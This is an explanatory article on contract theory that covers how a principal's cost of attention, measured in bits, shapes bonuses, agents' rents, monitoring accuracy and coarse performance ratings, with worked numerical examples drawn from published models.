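# Rationally inattentive principals: how the cost of attention limits the incentives a principal can offer

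## What is a rationally inattentive principal?

The manager of a large team can open every document her employees produce, and she could learn who had worked hard by reading them carefully. She does not read them all, because that would take hours from the rest of her job. Economists call her a *principal*, the party who delegates a task and sets the reward for it, and each employee an *agent*, the party who does the task and bears the cost of the effort. A rationally inattentive principal decides how closely to watch the agent by comparing what she would learn with the cost of the attention it would take. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), which applies the idea to managers' decisions, equates the cost of a unit of information with the value of the manager's attention in her other tasks.

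Most of the theory of incentives assumes that the principal is given a fixed amount of information for free.

### The standard model of hidden effort

The principal first offers a contract, which is a rule linking pay to what she will later observe. The agent accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, he chooses how hard to work, but she cannot see his choice. Effort and luck determine the output, which she observes before paying what the contract prescribes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) treats this as a game in which the agent responds to the contract with the action that is best for him. The problem of *moral hazard* arises because she receives the output while he bears the cost of the action, and she cannot tie pay to an action she doesn't see.

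The contract must satisfy two conditions. Under the *incentive constraint*, the agent must do at least as well by taking the action the principal wants as by taking any other. Under the *participation constraint*, he must do at least as well by accepting the contract as by walking away. Many models add *limited liability*, a minimum on his pay, usually zero, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot fine him.

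Suppose the agent either works, at a cost c to himself, or shirks at no cost. Work succeeds with probability p₁ and shirking with the lower probability p₀. The principal pays a bonus w for success and nothing for failure. He works only if

p₁w − c ≥ p₀w, which means w ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀).

At the smallest bonus that satisfies this, his expected pay exceeds the cost of his effort by p₀c / (p₁ − p₀). This surplus, called his *rent*, grows as p₀ approaches p₁ and success becomes weaker evidence of work.

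*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) gives an example with three levels of effort. Success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can idle at no cost and succeed one time in ten, make a half-hearted effort at a cost of 0.1 and succeed half the time, or work hard at a cost of 0.35 and always succeed. If the principal could observe his effort at no cost and write it into the contract, she would pay him 0.35 to work hard and keep 0.65. This outcome is called the *first best*. If she sees only success or failure, a bonus of 0.35 for success is not enough to make him work hard. It would only cover his cost, while half-hearted effort would earn him 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.075. She has to raise the bonus to 0.5 to make hard work as good for him as half-hearted effort. She then keeps 0.5, and he earns 0.15 more than his cost, which is his rent. She prefers this to offering a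 bonus of 0.25, which would get her half-hearted effort and leave her with 0.375.

The pay floor is important in this example. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that the principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average pay. She can in effect sell him the project for a fixed sum, and because he then keeps the whole output, he has every reason to work. Limited liability rules out this sale, because after a failure he would owe money he need not pay. Risk aversion also undermines it, because he would demand compensation for carrying the risk. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, assumes a risk-averse agent. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average. When the principal cannot observe that effort, it falls from 1 to 1/2, and the two parties' joint welfare, as Holmstrom measures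 it, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

### What a free signal is worth

The principal may be able to observe more than output. She might drop in on the agent, or ask a customer. Anything she observes that depends, perhaps noisily, on what he did or produced is a *signal*, and Holmstrom asked when a further signal y allows a better contract than output x alone. His answer is that it does so exactly when y carries some information about effort that x does not. Formally, y is worthless if the joint probability of x and y under effort a splits into two factors,

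f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

so that effort enters only through output. If the probability does not split this way, some contract that uses y makes both parties better off.

Suppose the repairman's machine can also break down because of a part he has no control over. A contract based on running time alone penalizes him for those failures. If the principal can find out which part failed, she can pay him more when the fault was outside his control and get the same effort for less pay on average.

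This result holds however noisy y is, because the principal can make pay depend on y only slightly. As that dependence shrinks, the harm from the added risk to the agent's pay falls faster than the benefit from better incentives, so a small enough dependence is an improvement. By this argument, even casual supervision helps both the principal and the agent.

Holmstrom's proposition requires that the signal cost nothing to obtain and to write into the contract. He also pointed out that it does not measure how valuable a signal is, which anyone paying for one would need to know. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, show that with a pay floor the value can be zero. In their example, success has probability 2/3 under high effort and 1/4 under low effort, and an extra signal is informative about effort only after a failure. The agent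 already gets nothing for failing, so a bad signal cannot lower his pay, and the principal has no use for the signal even when it is free. In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), the same economists observe that the benefits of a more precise signal are hard to quantify and compare with its cost.

### Measuring attention in bits

Weighing the two sides requires a unit of information. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, took one from the mathematics of communication. He modelled a decision-maker whose actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so many symbols a second. This model grew into the theory of *rational inattention*. In older models of costly information, a person typically buys a signal of a given form or does without. *Rational Inattention*, by Maćkowiak, Matějka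 and Wiederholt (2021), defines a rationally inattentive person as one who can have information in any form she likes but must use more attention to take in more of it, so she chooses both how much she knows and which mistakes she will make.

The usual measure of what she takes in rests on *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty as a number. If a variable X takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

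H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) *Mutual information* is the amount by which observing a second variable Y lowers the entropy of X on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − E[H(X | Y)].

A principal who thinks it equally likely that the agent worked or shirked has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose she runs a yes/no test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. Either result leaves her 90% sure that it is correct, so the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The test therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information. This amount would range from zero for a test no better than a coin toss to one bit for a perfect test.

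### The principal's problem

The inattentive principal maximizes

expected payoff − λ · I(what she could observe; what she does).

The payoff is the value of the output less the agent's pay. The *attention price* λ converts information into the same units. At λ = 0.1 per bit, the 90% test costs her about 0.053. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) simulate such managers in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* and interpret λ either as a limit on how much a person can process or as money spent on monitoring. The information term measures how much her actions depend on the information available to her. If she pays everyone the same whatever is in the files, the term is zero and so is her attention cost.

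Suppose a rationally inattentive principal has to make one decision, such as whether to accept a piece of work. The work is equally likely to be good or bad, and a right decision is worth d more to her than a wrong one. In the theory, she chooses an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−d/λ)), the logit formula, with λ now measured per nat. When d is 2.2 times λ, she chooses the 90% test. Doubling the stakes raises her accuracy to almost 99%. She never chooses certainty if λ is positive, and Csaba (2021) notes in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* that this is a general feature of costs proportional to mutual information. When the quality of the work varies more finely, she makes most of her errors on borderline cases and seldom rejects excellent work or accepts terrible work.

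The standard model assumes an information gap between the principal and the agent. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) separates the agent's true performance from the measure of it on which the principal can base pay, but it also takes that measure as given. The inattentive principal chooses the measure. Mu and colleagues therefore call inattention an "endogenous" source of information asymmetry, meaning that the model explains the gap instead of assuming it. The agent's private knowledge is whatever the principal has decided not to learn. In the shared drive example, he has no secrets, but he can still shirk because he can predict what she will leave unread. The principal has reason to look more closely if she raises the stakes or if attention takes less effort, and an agent who expects this has reason to behave differently. James Mirrlees studied contracts with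 costly assessment of output as early as 1976, though Mu and colleagues describe his results as mostly qualitative.

Some related papers use the same mathematics for a different problem. In *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), a principal hires an agent to find something out for her, and the agent bears the cost of learning it. She can't see how he learned or what he found. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) studies a similar expert, whose bonus depends on his report and on some evidence that the principal obtains separately. In both models the inattentive party is the agent, and the principal wants him to pay attention. In this report it is the principal whose attention is scarce, and the agent may be doing other kinds of work, such as writing software or answering telephones.

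### Three ways to price attention

Mutual information is one price scheme among several, and the choice between them affects the results.

The simplest way to model the cost of attention is to assign a cost to each inspection. Ezra and colleagues give a separate cost to each set of actions the principal might check. In their example, checking whether the agent worked hard costs her 0.1. An inspection is a discrete event, like a visit from an auditor, and she can't adjust what it reveals. Checking several things together can cost less than checking each separately, as when one monitoring program tracks several measures for less than the price of separate programs.

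In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) assume that two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs, so a survey of 100 customers costs ten times as much as a survey of 10. They derive the whole cost function from this rule, a matching rule for signals that arrive only some of the time, and two technical conditions. The function is a weighted sum of expected log-likelihood ratios. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a signal is under one action than under another, so the principal's cost is proportional to the strength of the evidence she can expect.

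The third scheme sets the cost at λ per bit. The table compares the three schemes on some simple tests. Each column is scaled so that one 90% test at even odds has a cost of 1.

| What the principal buys | Per inspection | Per independent signal | Per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 90% test, even odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent 90% tests, even odds | 2, less any discount | 2 | 1.40 |
| One 99% test, even odds | whatever that inspection costs | 2.56 | 1.73 |
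| One 90% test, when she is already 95% sure he worked | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| One 90% test, when she is certain he worked | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The per-bit column differs because mutual information depends on what the principal believed beforehand. A second test partly repeats the first, so it removes less uncertainty and has a lower attention cost. A test of something she already knows has no attention cost because it removes no uncertainty.

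Whether that is sensible depends on what the cost stands for. In Pomatto and colleagues' newspaper example, rational inattention describes the reader's effort in taking the paper in, while their own cost function describes what the publisher spends to produce it. A reader who already knows the story can skim, but the publisher's bill stays the same. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule that a market price or a physical cost should not depend on the buyer's beliefs. Maćkowiak and colleagues, who favour the per-bit cost as a benchmark, limit its use in much the same way. They think it fits repeated decisions where information is plentiful and a person can ask exactly the question she wants answered. It fits badly where the information comes in only one form, as for an oil prospector who has to drill a test well. The manager with the shared drive looks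 like the first case if she does the reading herself, but she is closer to the second if she hires an auditor at a day rate.

### Deciding before or after the work

The remaining choice is when the principal decides how to monitor. In Li and Yang (2018), *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, she commits in advance to both a wage scheme and the system that will sort the agent's performance data into ratings. The agent then chooses his effort, the system rates the resulting data, and she pays the wage for that rating. The leading example is speech-analysis software in a call centre, which the firm sets up before agents take any calls. The monitoring cost can be the entropy of the rating, which is closely related to the per-bit price. Ezra and colleagues likewise have the principal commit in advance to a payment and to the probability of each inspection.

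Without commitment, the principal announces only how pay will depend on what she finds. After the agent works or shirks, she decides how closely to look. He has to guess how closely she will look, and she has to guess how hard he worked. In equilibrium, both guess correctly. Under commitment, she looks to make him work. Without it, his effort is already fixed when she decides whether to look, so she will do so only if what she finds might save her money or improve a later decision.

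The timing and the price scheme interact. If the principal pays a flat fee per inspection and can commit, she can announce random checks that keep the agent working, even though she fully expects every check to find that he did. Without commitment, she would drop those checks, since she would be paying to confirm what she already believes. Under a per-bit price, the same checks on his effort would cost her nothing, because there is no uncertainty left for them to remove, and that zero cost is itself a problem for the cost function. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, trace difficulties of this kind to costs that depend on beliefs when those beliefs are part of the equilibrium.

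## How does an attention cost limit the incentives a principal can offer?

The agent again either works, at a cost c to himself, or shirks at no cost. He is risk-neutral, and his pay cannot fall below zero. The principal can buy a test of his effort that comes out "good" or "bad". The test is right with probability q whether he worked or shirked. Before he chooses, she commits to the test and to a bonus w for a good result. This invented example, with numbers picked for convenience, is enough to show how a cost of attention affects the agent's pay.

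### Paying for accuracy

The agent collects the bonus with probability q if he works and 1 − q if he shirks, so the incentive constraint requires a bonus of at least c / (2q − 1). At the smallest such bonus, his expected pay is cq / (2q − 1) and his rent is c(1 − q) / (2q − 1). Let c be 1 from here on. With a perfect test, the principal pays 1 and the agent earns no rent. With a 90% test, she has to offer 1.25, and his rent is 0.125. With a 60% test, she has to offer 5, and his rent is 2, because a shirker would pass four times in ten and collect 2 on average, and working must leave the agent at least as well off.

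The test costs the principal λ per bit. If working and shirking are equally likely beforehand, the test provides 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The model uses these even odds instead of the principal's actual beliefs so that the cost depends only on the test and does not fall to zero when she is sure that the agent works.

Li and Yang avoid the same difficulty by basing the attention cost on the entropy of the agent's rating, calculated as if he worked. That suits their call centre, where software sorts data the firm already has, but they warn that it may not suit the cost of running experiments. It would not suit this example, because a perfect test always gives a good result when the agent works. The result then has no entropy, so the best test would cost nothing.

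With the odds fixed, the principal's total cost of getting the agent to work is

q / (2q − 1) + λ(1 − H(q)).

Slightly raising the test's accuracy, q, saves the principal 1 / (2q − 1)² in pay per unit of accuracy and adds λ log₂(q / (1 − q)) per unit to her attention cost. She chooses the q at which the two are equal. The marginal saving is very large when q is near one half, but it falls toward 1 as q approaches 1, while the marginal attention cost grows without limit, so she never chooses a perfect test.

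| Attention price λ | Accuracy she buys | Bonus | Agent's rent | Attention cost | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.77 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 2.11 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.06 |

Suppose the agent's effort is worth 1.8 to the principal and costs him 1. It creates a surplus of 0.8, all of which she would keep if observation were free. At λ = 1 she still pays for the effort but keeps only 0.20 of the surplus. The agent gets 0.26, and the remaining 0.34 is spent on attention. At λ = 3 getting him to work would cost her at least 2.06, more than the 1.8 she would gain, so she offers no incentive, he shirks, and the whole surplus is lost.

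### The agent's rent rises, then disappears

The agent's rent is zero when observation is free and rises with the attention cost λ, to about 0.26 at λ = 1 and about 0.39 as λ approaches 1.7. There the principal's total cost reaches 1.8 and she gives up on incentives, so the rent drops to zero, where it remains at λ = 3. The agent therefore does best when λ is just below 1.7. If λ rises slightly further, he loses the full 0.39, while the principal loses almost nothing because she was barely breaking even.

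The exact figures depend on the even odds and the symmetric test, but the rise and fall occur at any odds and with any attention cost that equals λ times an increasing function of accuracy. Li and Yang prove the part about pay for a risk-averse agent and any amount of performance data. When the monitoring cost rises, the principal uses no more information than before, and her expected wage bill is at least as high. If a contract chosen at the higher cost used less information and also lowered expected pay, she would already have chosen it at the lower cost. Some of the extra pay in their model compensates the agent for risk and is not rent. Mu and colleagues also found higher agent welfare under attention costs in their one-period simulations.

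Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, found that an outsider who chooses what the principal observes can set the agent's rent anywhere from zero to the whole surplus above what she could get without motivating him. The result assumes that observation costs her nothing and that she then writes the contract that is best for her. A signal with two values and a single bonus are enough to produce any rent in this range. In the example, if the outsider gave her a test that always passes an agent who worked and passes a shirker with probability 0.286, she would have to offer a bonus of 1 / (1 − 0.286), or 1.4, and the agent's rent would be 0.4. If the test passed a shirker with probability 0.444, the bonus would be 1.8 and the agent would receive the entire surplus of 0.8.

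In the example, an inattentive principal never leaves the agent that much rent, because she also bears the attention cost of the test. When his rent reaches 0.39, that cost has used up the rest of the surplus.

### A ceiling on the bonus

The principal in the table can always make up for a worse test with a larger bonus. But suppose she cannot pay more than B, perhaps because that is her whole budget. The incentives she can offer then depend on how much the probabilities of the test results differ between the two actions. The usual measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of results. It is 0 when each result is equally likely under both actions, and 1 when no result can occur under both. For the test in the example, it is 2q − 1.

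If pay lies between 0 and B, working can raise the agent's expected pay by at most B times this distance. He will therefore work only if

c ≤ B × (total variation distance).

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that the principal can reach this limit. In its model, a client pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The provider secretly chooses how much training data to buy, and the client measures accuracy on her own validation set. When the provider chooses between two amounts of data, the smallest payment ceiling that can induce the larger purchase is the difference in cost divided by the total variation distance. The client pays the full amount for any result that is at least as likely under the larger dataset as under the smaller one, and nothing otherwise.

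Saig and colleagues also prove that this contract is equivalent to the best statistical test between the two hypotheses. The test can err by passing an agent who shirked or failing one who worked. At the lowest ceiling that motivates the agent, the two error rates add up to 1 − c/B, where c is the agent's cost and B is the ceiling. If the agent's cost is 80% of the ceiling, the error rates total 0.2. Using learning curves measured on images of handwritten digits, they calculated that the client needs a smaller maximum payment when her validation set is larger, so she can spend more on checking to reduce the bonus she has to offer.

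An agent with several ways to shirk can be harder to catch. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for a contract that must work whatever the lesser actions cost, as long as none saves the agent more than a known amount. The distance in the denominator is measured from the wanted action to the mixture of lesser actions that most resembles it. A test that distinguishes hard work from each shortcut separately could still do badly against an agent who switches between shortcuts.

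To turn the distance into a quantity of information, take the average of the two distributions of results, one for working and one for shirking. Each of them lies at half the total variation distance from that average. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a floor under *relative entropy*, which measures in nats how far one distribution departs from another: it is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The information I in the test, at even odds, is the mean of the two relative entropies from the average. So I is at least half the square of the full distance, and

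c ≤ B√(2I).

Because of the square root, if the ceiling halves, the principal needs about four times as much information to motivate the same effort.

The two-result test requires exactly 1 − H(q) bits, with q = (1 + c/B) / 2. If the agent's effort costs a fifth of the ceiling, the test must be 60% accurate, which requires 0.03 bits. If his effort costs four fifths of the ceiling, the test must be 90% accurate, which requires 0.53 bits. Pinsker's inequality gives 0.03 and 0.46, so it is nearly exact for weak incentives and somewhat too low for strong ones. No other test can provide the same incentives with fewer bits than the exact figures. At even odds, the total variation distance determines how often the principal's best guess about the agent would be wrong, and among all tests with the same error rate, the symmetric one leaves her with the most uncertainty.

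The closest published bound is in Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*. They consider N agents whose rewards lie between 0 and B. Each agent's performance is noisy, so that every possible outcome has at least probability π whatever he does. If the principal's signal can carry at most C nats about everyone's performance, then the gain from shirking that she can overcome, averaged over the agents, is no more than

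(1 − 2π) B √(2C / πN).

Their proof also uses Pinsker's inequality. They construct a case in which the principal achieves (1 − 2π)B√(C/N), so at a given noise level nobody can improve the formula by more than a constant factor.

The noise in their model, like the even odds in the example, leaves the principal something to learn even when she is sure that everyone is working. Without noise the bound fails, as Sugaya and Wolitzky show with a signal that reveals only whether anyone has shirked. That signal never carries more than one bit, yet a fixed bonus tied to it can motivate any number of agents, because one agent's shirking is enough to trigger it. Bits measure incentives well only if they count what the principal would learn about an agent who might have behaved differently.

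### Costlier, weaker or absent

The floor on pay and the ceiling limit incentives in different ways. Because the principal cannot pay less than zero, the agent's expected pay for working can be at most q / (1 − q) times his expected pay for shirking. With a test that is right 60% of the time, that ratio is 1.5, so a gap of 1 requires expected pay of at least 2 for shirking and 3 for working. The principal can still induce effort, but she must pay more for it than she would without the floor.

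The ceiling limits the gap to (2q − 1)B. If B is 2, a 90% test can motivate work that costs the agent up to 1.6, a 75% test up to 1, and a 60% test only up to 0.4. An agent who can choose how thoroughly to work will work less thoroughly for a less attentive principal, however much she would have been willing to pay for better work.

The principal offers no incentive when the lowest-cost arrangement that works costs more than the effort is worth. At λ = 1, the principal in the table would choose an 83% test and a bonus of 1.51. If she can't pay more than 1.25, she has to use a 90% test instead. This ceiling hurts both sides, raising her total cost from 1.60 to 1.66 and halving the agent's rent to 0.125. It also lowers the λ at which she stops offering an incentive from 1.7 to about 1.27.

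### When a bigger bonus can replace attention

If the principal could fine the agent, she would need very little attention. Suppose she uses a test that is right 51% of the time, which provides about 0.0003 bits, and pays the agent 25.5 for a good result and fines him 24.5 for a bad one. If he works, he receives 1 on average, which just covers his cost of working. If he shirks, he receives 0.49 × 25.5 − 0.51 × 24.5 = 0 on average. He nets zero either way, so he is willing to work. The principal pays 1 on average, and her attention cost is almost zero even at λ = 3.

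The pay floor rules out the fine. The principal could still get by with little information on average by checking very rarely and paying a very large bonus for passing, but a ceiling on pay rules that out too.

Risk aversion has much the same effect as a ceiling. Under the 51% test with fines, the standard deviation of the agent's pay is about 25, for work that costs him 1. A 90% test with the same average pay would reduce it to 0.375. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky show more generally that the incentive is at most the square root of the product of the reward's variance and the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how much the likelihood ratio varies from one result to another. A worse test has a smaller divergence, so the variance of pay has to grow in proportion to keep the same incentive. A risk-averse agent wants compensation for that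 variance, so a principal who saves on attention has to pay the agent more for bearing risk.

*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* shows that ranking performance measures for agents with every possible attitude to risk gives the same order as ranking them for a risk-neutral agent whose pay has both a floor and a ceiling. This is because a risk-averse agent limits both the rewards and the penalties the principal can usefully offer. Very high pay may add little to his satisfaction, and the threat of very heavy losses would make him reject the contract. If the principal could pay or charge any amount, a performance measure would matter only for which actions it lets her motivate at all, and in the example a 51% test would be as good as a perfect one.

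Some principals reward an agent mainly by continuing to deal with him. His patience then takes the place of the bonus. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, bound the incentives in such relationships by a multiple of

√(δ / (1 − δ) × C / N),

where δ is the weight that each party puts on the next period relative to the present one. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes up for an elevenfold drop in information per agent. The same formula implies that an agent who expects to leave soon needs closer watching, because the principal has little future business left to withhold.

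## Why do costly observations lead to coarse ratings and single bonuses?

The cost of attention also affects the form of the agent's pay. If information about effort is free, Holmstrom's result implies that the principal should use every informative detail, so small differences in performance should lead to small differences in pay. Many employers instead sort their staff into a few grades, or pay a fixed bonus to anyone who meets a standard. Attention costs can explain this, but the explanation depends on what the principal can choose when she acquires information.

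### Paying for a less noisy reading

Mirrlees (1976), in *The Optimal Structure of Incentives and Authority Within an Organization*, considered a principal who observes performance imperfectly. As Mu and colleagues describe the model, she picks a number θ that determines how noisy her reading of output is, and her attention cost is θ². The best pay schedule has the form

w(z) = max(Az + B, C)^(1/ρ),

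where z is the output as she reads it, A, B and C are constants, and ρ measures how strongly the agent dislikes risks that are proportional to his pay.

The formula comes from a condition that holds in most models of hidden effort. At each reading, raising the agent's utility slightly costs the principal 1/u′(w) per unit of utility, where u′(w) is the utility he gets from one more unit of money. She sets his pay so that this cost rises linearly with the strength of the evidence that he worked. For an agent with constant relative risk aversion ρ, 1/u′(w) equals w^ρ. If the noise follows a bell curve, the strength of the evidence rises linearly with z. So w^ρ = Az + B, except where the pay floor applies.

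Suppose A is 1, B is 0, C is 1 and ρ is 2. The agent earns 1 if his measured output is 1 or less, 2 if it is 4, and 3 if it is 9. His pay rises smoothly between those values. Mu and colleagues found nearly the same shape in simulation.

This contract has no coarse ratings, although attention is costly. The principal can choose how precise the reading is, but at any level of precision it can take any value, and each value above the floor has its own wage. Coarse ratings or a single bonus can arise only if she can also choose what kind of information she receives.

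### Sorting performance data into ratings

In Li and Yang's call-centre model, the principal already has data and chooses how to sort it into ratings. The agent's pay cannot fall below zero. The attention cost depends only on how often each rating occurs, and it rises whenever she splits a rating in two.

Each piece of data ω has a value

Z(ω) = 1 − p₀(ω) / p₁(ω),

where p₁ and p₀ are its probabilities if the agent works and if he shirks. Data that are equally likely either way have a value of 0. Data half as likely from a shirker have a value of 1/2, and data twice as likely from a shirker have a value of −1. The *z-value* of a rating is the average of Z over the data in it, assuming that the agent works. If 30% of working agents and 20% of shirkers receive a rating, its z-value is 1/3. The incentive constraint becomes

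Σ (probability of the rating if he works) × u(pay) × (z-value) ≥ c,

where c is the cost of his effort.

A rating affects pay only through its z-value. If two ratings had the same z-value, the principal would pay the same wage for both, so she could merge them and lower her attention cost without changing the agent's pay or incentives. Ratings with negative z-values are evidence of shirking, so she pays nothing for any of them and can also merge them. The best scale therefore has one unpaid rating, and every other rating has its own positive wage. If she chooses a finer scale, she uses it to distinguish good performance from very good performance.

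Cutoffs separate the ratings because, without them, the principal could swap calls between ratings and pay less. Suppose 1% of calls earn a bonus with a Z of 0.1, while another 1% miss it with a Z of 0.3. If the principal swaps the two groups, an agent who works gets the bonus as often as before, so his expected pay and her attention cost stay the same. But his gain from working rises by 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.1) times the satisfaction he gets from the bonus, so she can motivate him with slightly less pay. She can keep swapping until every call in a better-paid rating has a higher Z than every call in a worse-paid one. Li and Yang extend the argument to several agents and several tasks, where the data have more than one z-value.

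The cutoffs apply to the evidence of effort, which need not rise with output. A call-centre agent who finishes an unusually large number of calls may be hanging up on customers. If shirkers produce such high counts more often than diligent agents do, those counts belong in the lowest rating.

### When is a third rating worth buying?

Li and Yang work through a case in which the agent's satisfaction from pay w is √w and Z is equally likely to take any value between −1/2 and 1/2 if he works. The attention cost depends only on the number of ratings. With N ratings, the nth cutoff is at

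(2n − 1) / (4N − 2).

With two ratings, the cutoff is therefore 1/6. An agent who works gets the better rating with probability 1/3, and one who shirks gets it with probability 2/9. The gap is 1/9, so the bonus must give him satisfaction of 9c, which takes a payment of 81c². The principal pays the bonus a third of the time, so the average payment is 27c².

Li and Yang's formula for the lowest expected pay gives the other rows of this table.

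| Number of ratings | Cutoffs | Pay for each rating | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 0, 81c² | 27c² |
| 3 | 1/10, 3/10 | 0, 25c², 100c² | 25c² |
| 4 | 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 | 0, 12.25c², 49c², 110.25c² | 24.5c² |
| Unlimited | none | rises smoothly from 0 to 144c² | 24c² |

A third rating reduces expected pay by 2c², so it is worth adding only if it raises the attention cost by less than that. A fourth would save another 0.5c² and a fifth another 0.2c². With N ratings, expected pay exceeds 24c², the amount under perfect use of the data, by 6c² / (N(N − 1)), so the benefit of further ratings shrinks quickly. Even with two ratings, the principal pays only an eighth more than that minimum. The noise in the data raises expected pay far more than the coarseness of the scale does, since she would pay only c² if she could observe effort directly.

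If the attention cost is instead λ per bit of entropy in the rating, the third rating is worth adding as long as λ is below about 4.8c². The principal also makes the paid ratings slightly rarer, because a less even distribution of ratings has lower entropy. Li and Yang's simulations with an entropy cost allowed up to 100 ratings, but the principal typically used fewer, even when the attention cost was low.

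The sharp cutoffs depend on requiring that the same data always produce the same rating. Li and Yang defend this requirement on practical grounds, since employees who suspect that their ratings reflect something other than performance may appeal, sue or leave. In an appendix, they drop it and use mutual information to measure the cost of the rating. The chance of a better rating then rises smoothly with z, following the same kind of logit curve as the inattentive principal's accuracy in a simple decision. An agent near the old cutoff could receive either rating. Better ratings still bring higher pay, but the principal no longer devotes attention to separating cases that differ only slightly.

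### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

This model explains why the principal uses few ratings, but she would use more if the cost of attention were low enough. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) obtain a single bonus at any positive cost of attention. Their principal starts with no data. She buys independent signals about the agent's effort one at a time, at a constant cost each, and decides after each one whether to buy another.

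In the model, the signals form a running record that drifts upward at a rate equal to the agent's effort a, with continuous random noise. Watching the record for a time t costs the principal λt. The agent chooses his effort once, before she starts watching, so time only measures how many signals she has seen. The principal wants the agent to choose a particular effort a*, and she commits in advance to rules for when to stop watching and what to pay, subject to a minimum wage.

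Her problem looks difficult because both rules could depend on the whole history of the record. Georgiadis and Szentes simplify it in several steps.

**Reducing the record to a score.** If the principal stops at time t with the record at X, the *score* is

s = X − a*t,

the amount by which the record is ahead of what the wanted effort would produce on average. She should base pay on the score alone. Knowing where the record stood halfway through would tell her nothing more about effort. If the agent chooses a*, the score is pure noise and averages zero. If he works slightly harder, each score becomes more or less likely in proportion to s. To discourage small reductions in effort, the average of s × u(pay) must therefore be at least the marginal cost of effort.

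Every stopping rule with a finite expected duration produces a distribution of final scores with mean zero. Conversely, by a known result about random processes, the principal can produce any mean-zero distribution with finite variance by choosing a suitable stopping rule. The shortest expected watching time that achieves this equals the variance of the scores. She can therefore choose the distribution directly instead of a stopping rule, at a cost of λ times its variance.

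**Finding the best scores.** Let m be the value to her of one more unit of incentive. Apart from a constant, her net cost of stopping at score s is

pay − m × s × u(pay) + λs².

At low scores she pays the minimum, and the graph of this net cost bends upward because of the watching cost λs². Once the score is high enough for her to raise pay, the graph bends downward, because further increases in the score add more and more to the incentive. At very high scores the watching cost dominates, and the graph bends upward again.

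The scores must average zero, so the principal chooses the combination that meets this condition at the lowest average net cost. She can find it by drawing a straight line that touches the graph of net cost from below. If the line touches at one negative and one positive score, the net cost of every other score lies above the line, and using any of them would raise her average cost. She therefore uses only those two scores. She keeps watching while the score is between them and stops when it reaches either one, because further watching would then cost more than it is worth.

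**Finding the value of incentives.** If m is too low, the principal doesn't watch the agent, so the agent has no incentive. If m is too high, she provides more incentive than she needs. Georgiadis and Szentes show that exactly one value of m makes the incentive constraint hold with equality if the agent's utility meets the conditions discussed below.

The principal therefore stops watching when the record reaches either of two parallel lines, one above the expected path and one below it. She pays the base wage if the record reaches the lower line and adds a fixed bonus if it reaches the upper line. If the lines are at scores of h and −l, an agent who chooses a* receives the bonus with probability l / (h + l), and the expected watching cost is λhl.

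The next table applies this to an invented example in which the agent's satisfaction from pay equals the natural logarithm of pay, and the base wage and the marginal cost of the effort the principal wants are both 1.

| Attention price λ | Lower and upper scores | Chance of the bonus | Bonus | Expected bonus cost | Watching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.59 and 7.2 | 8% | 5.2 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
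| 1 | −0.54 and 2.9 | 16% | 7.9 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| 5 | −0.49 and 1.7 | 23% | 12.8 | 2.91 | 4.13 |

When attention costs more, the principal accepts weaker evidence and pays a larger bonus more often. Georgiadis and Szentes found the same changes over this range of attention prices in simulations with a slightly less risk-averse agent. The bonus replaces some of the attention, but her total spending on attention still rises because each unit costs more.

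When the principal wants more effort, she both watches more and offers a larger bonus. A firm that pays large bonuses may therefore be saving on attention or asking for harder work, and we can't tell which from the size of the bonus alone.

### When the single bonus fails

The agent must be sufficiently averse to risk. Georgiadis and Szentes require that u′(w)³ / u″(w), which is negative, rise steadily toward zero as pay w increases. Here u′ is the value of extra money to the agent, and u″ measures how quickly that value falls. Constant absolute risk aversion always meets this condition, but constant relative risk aversion meets it only if its coefficient is above 1/2.

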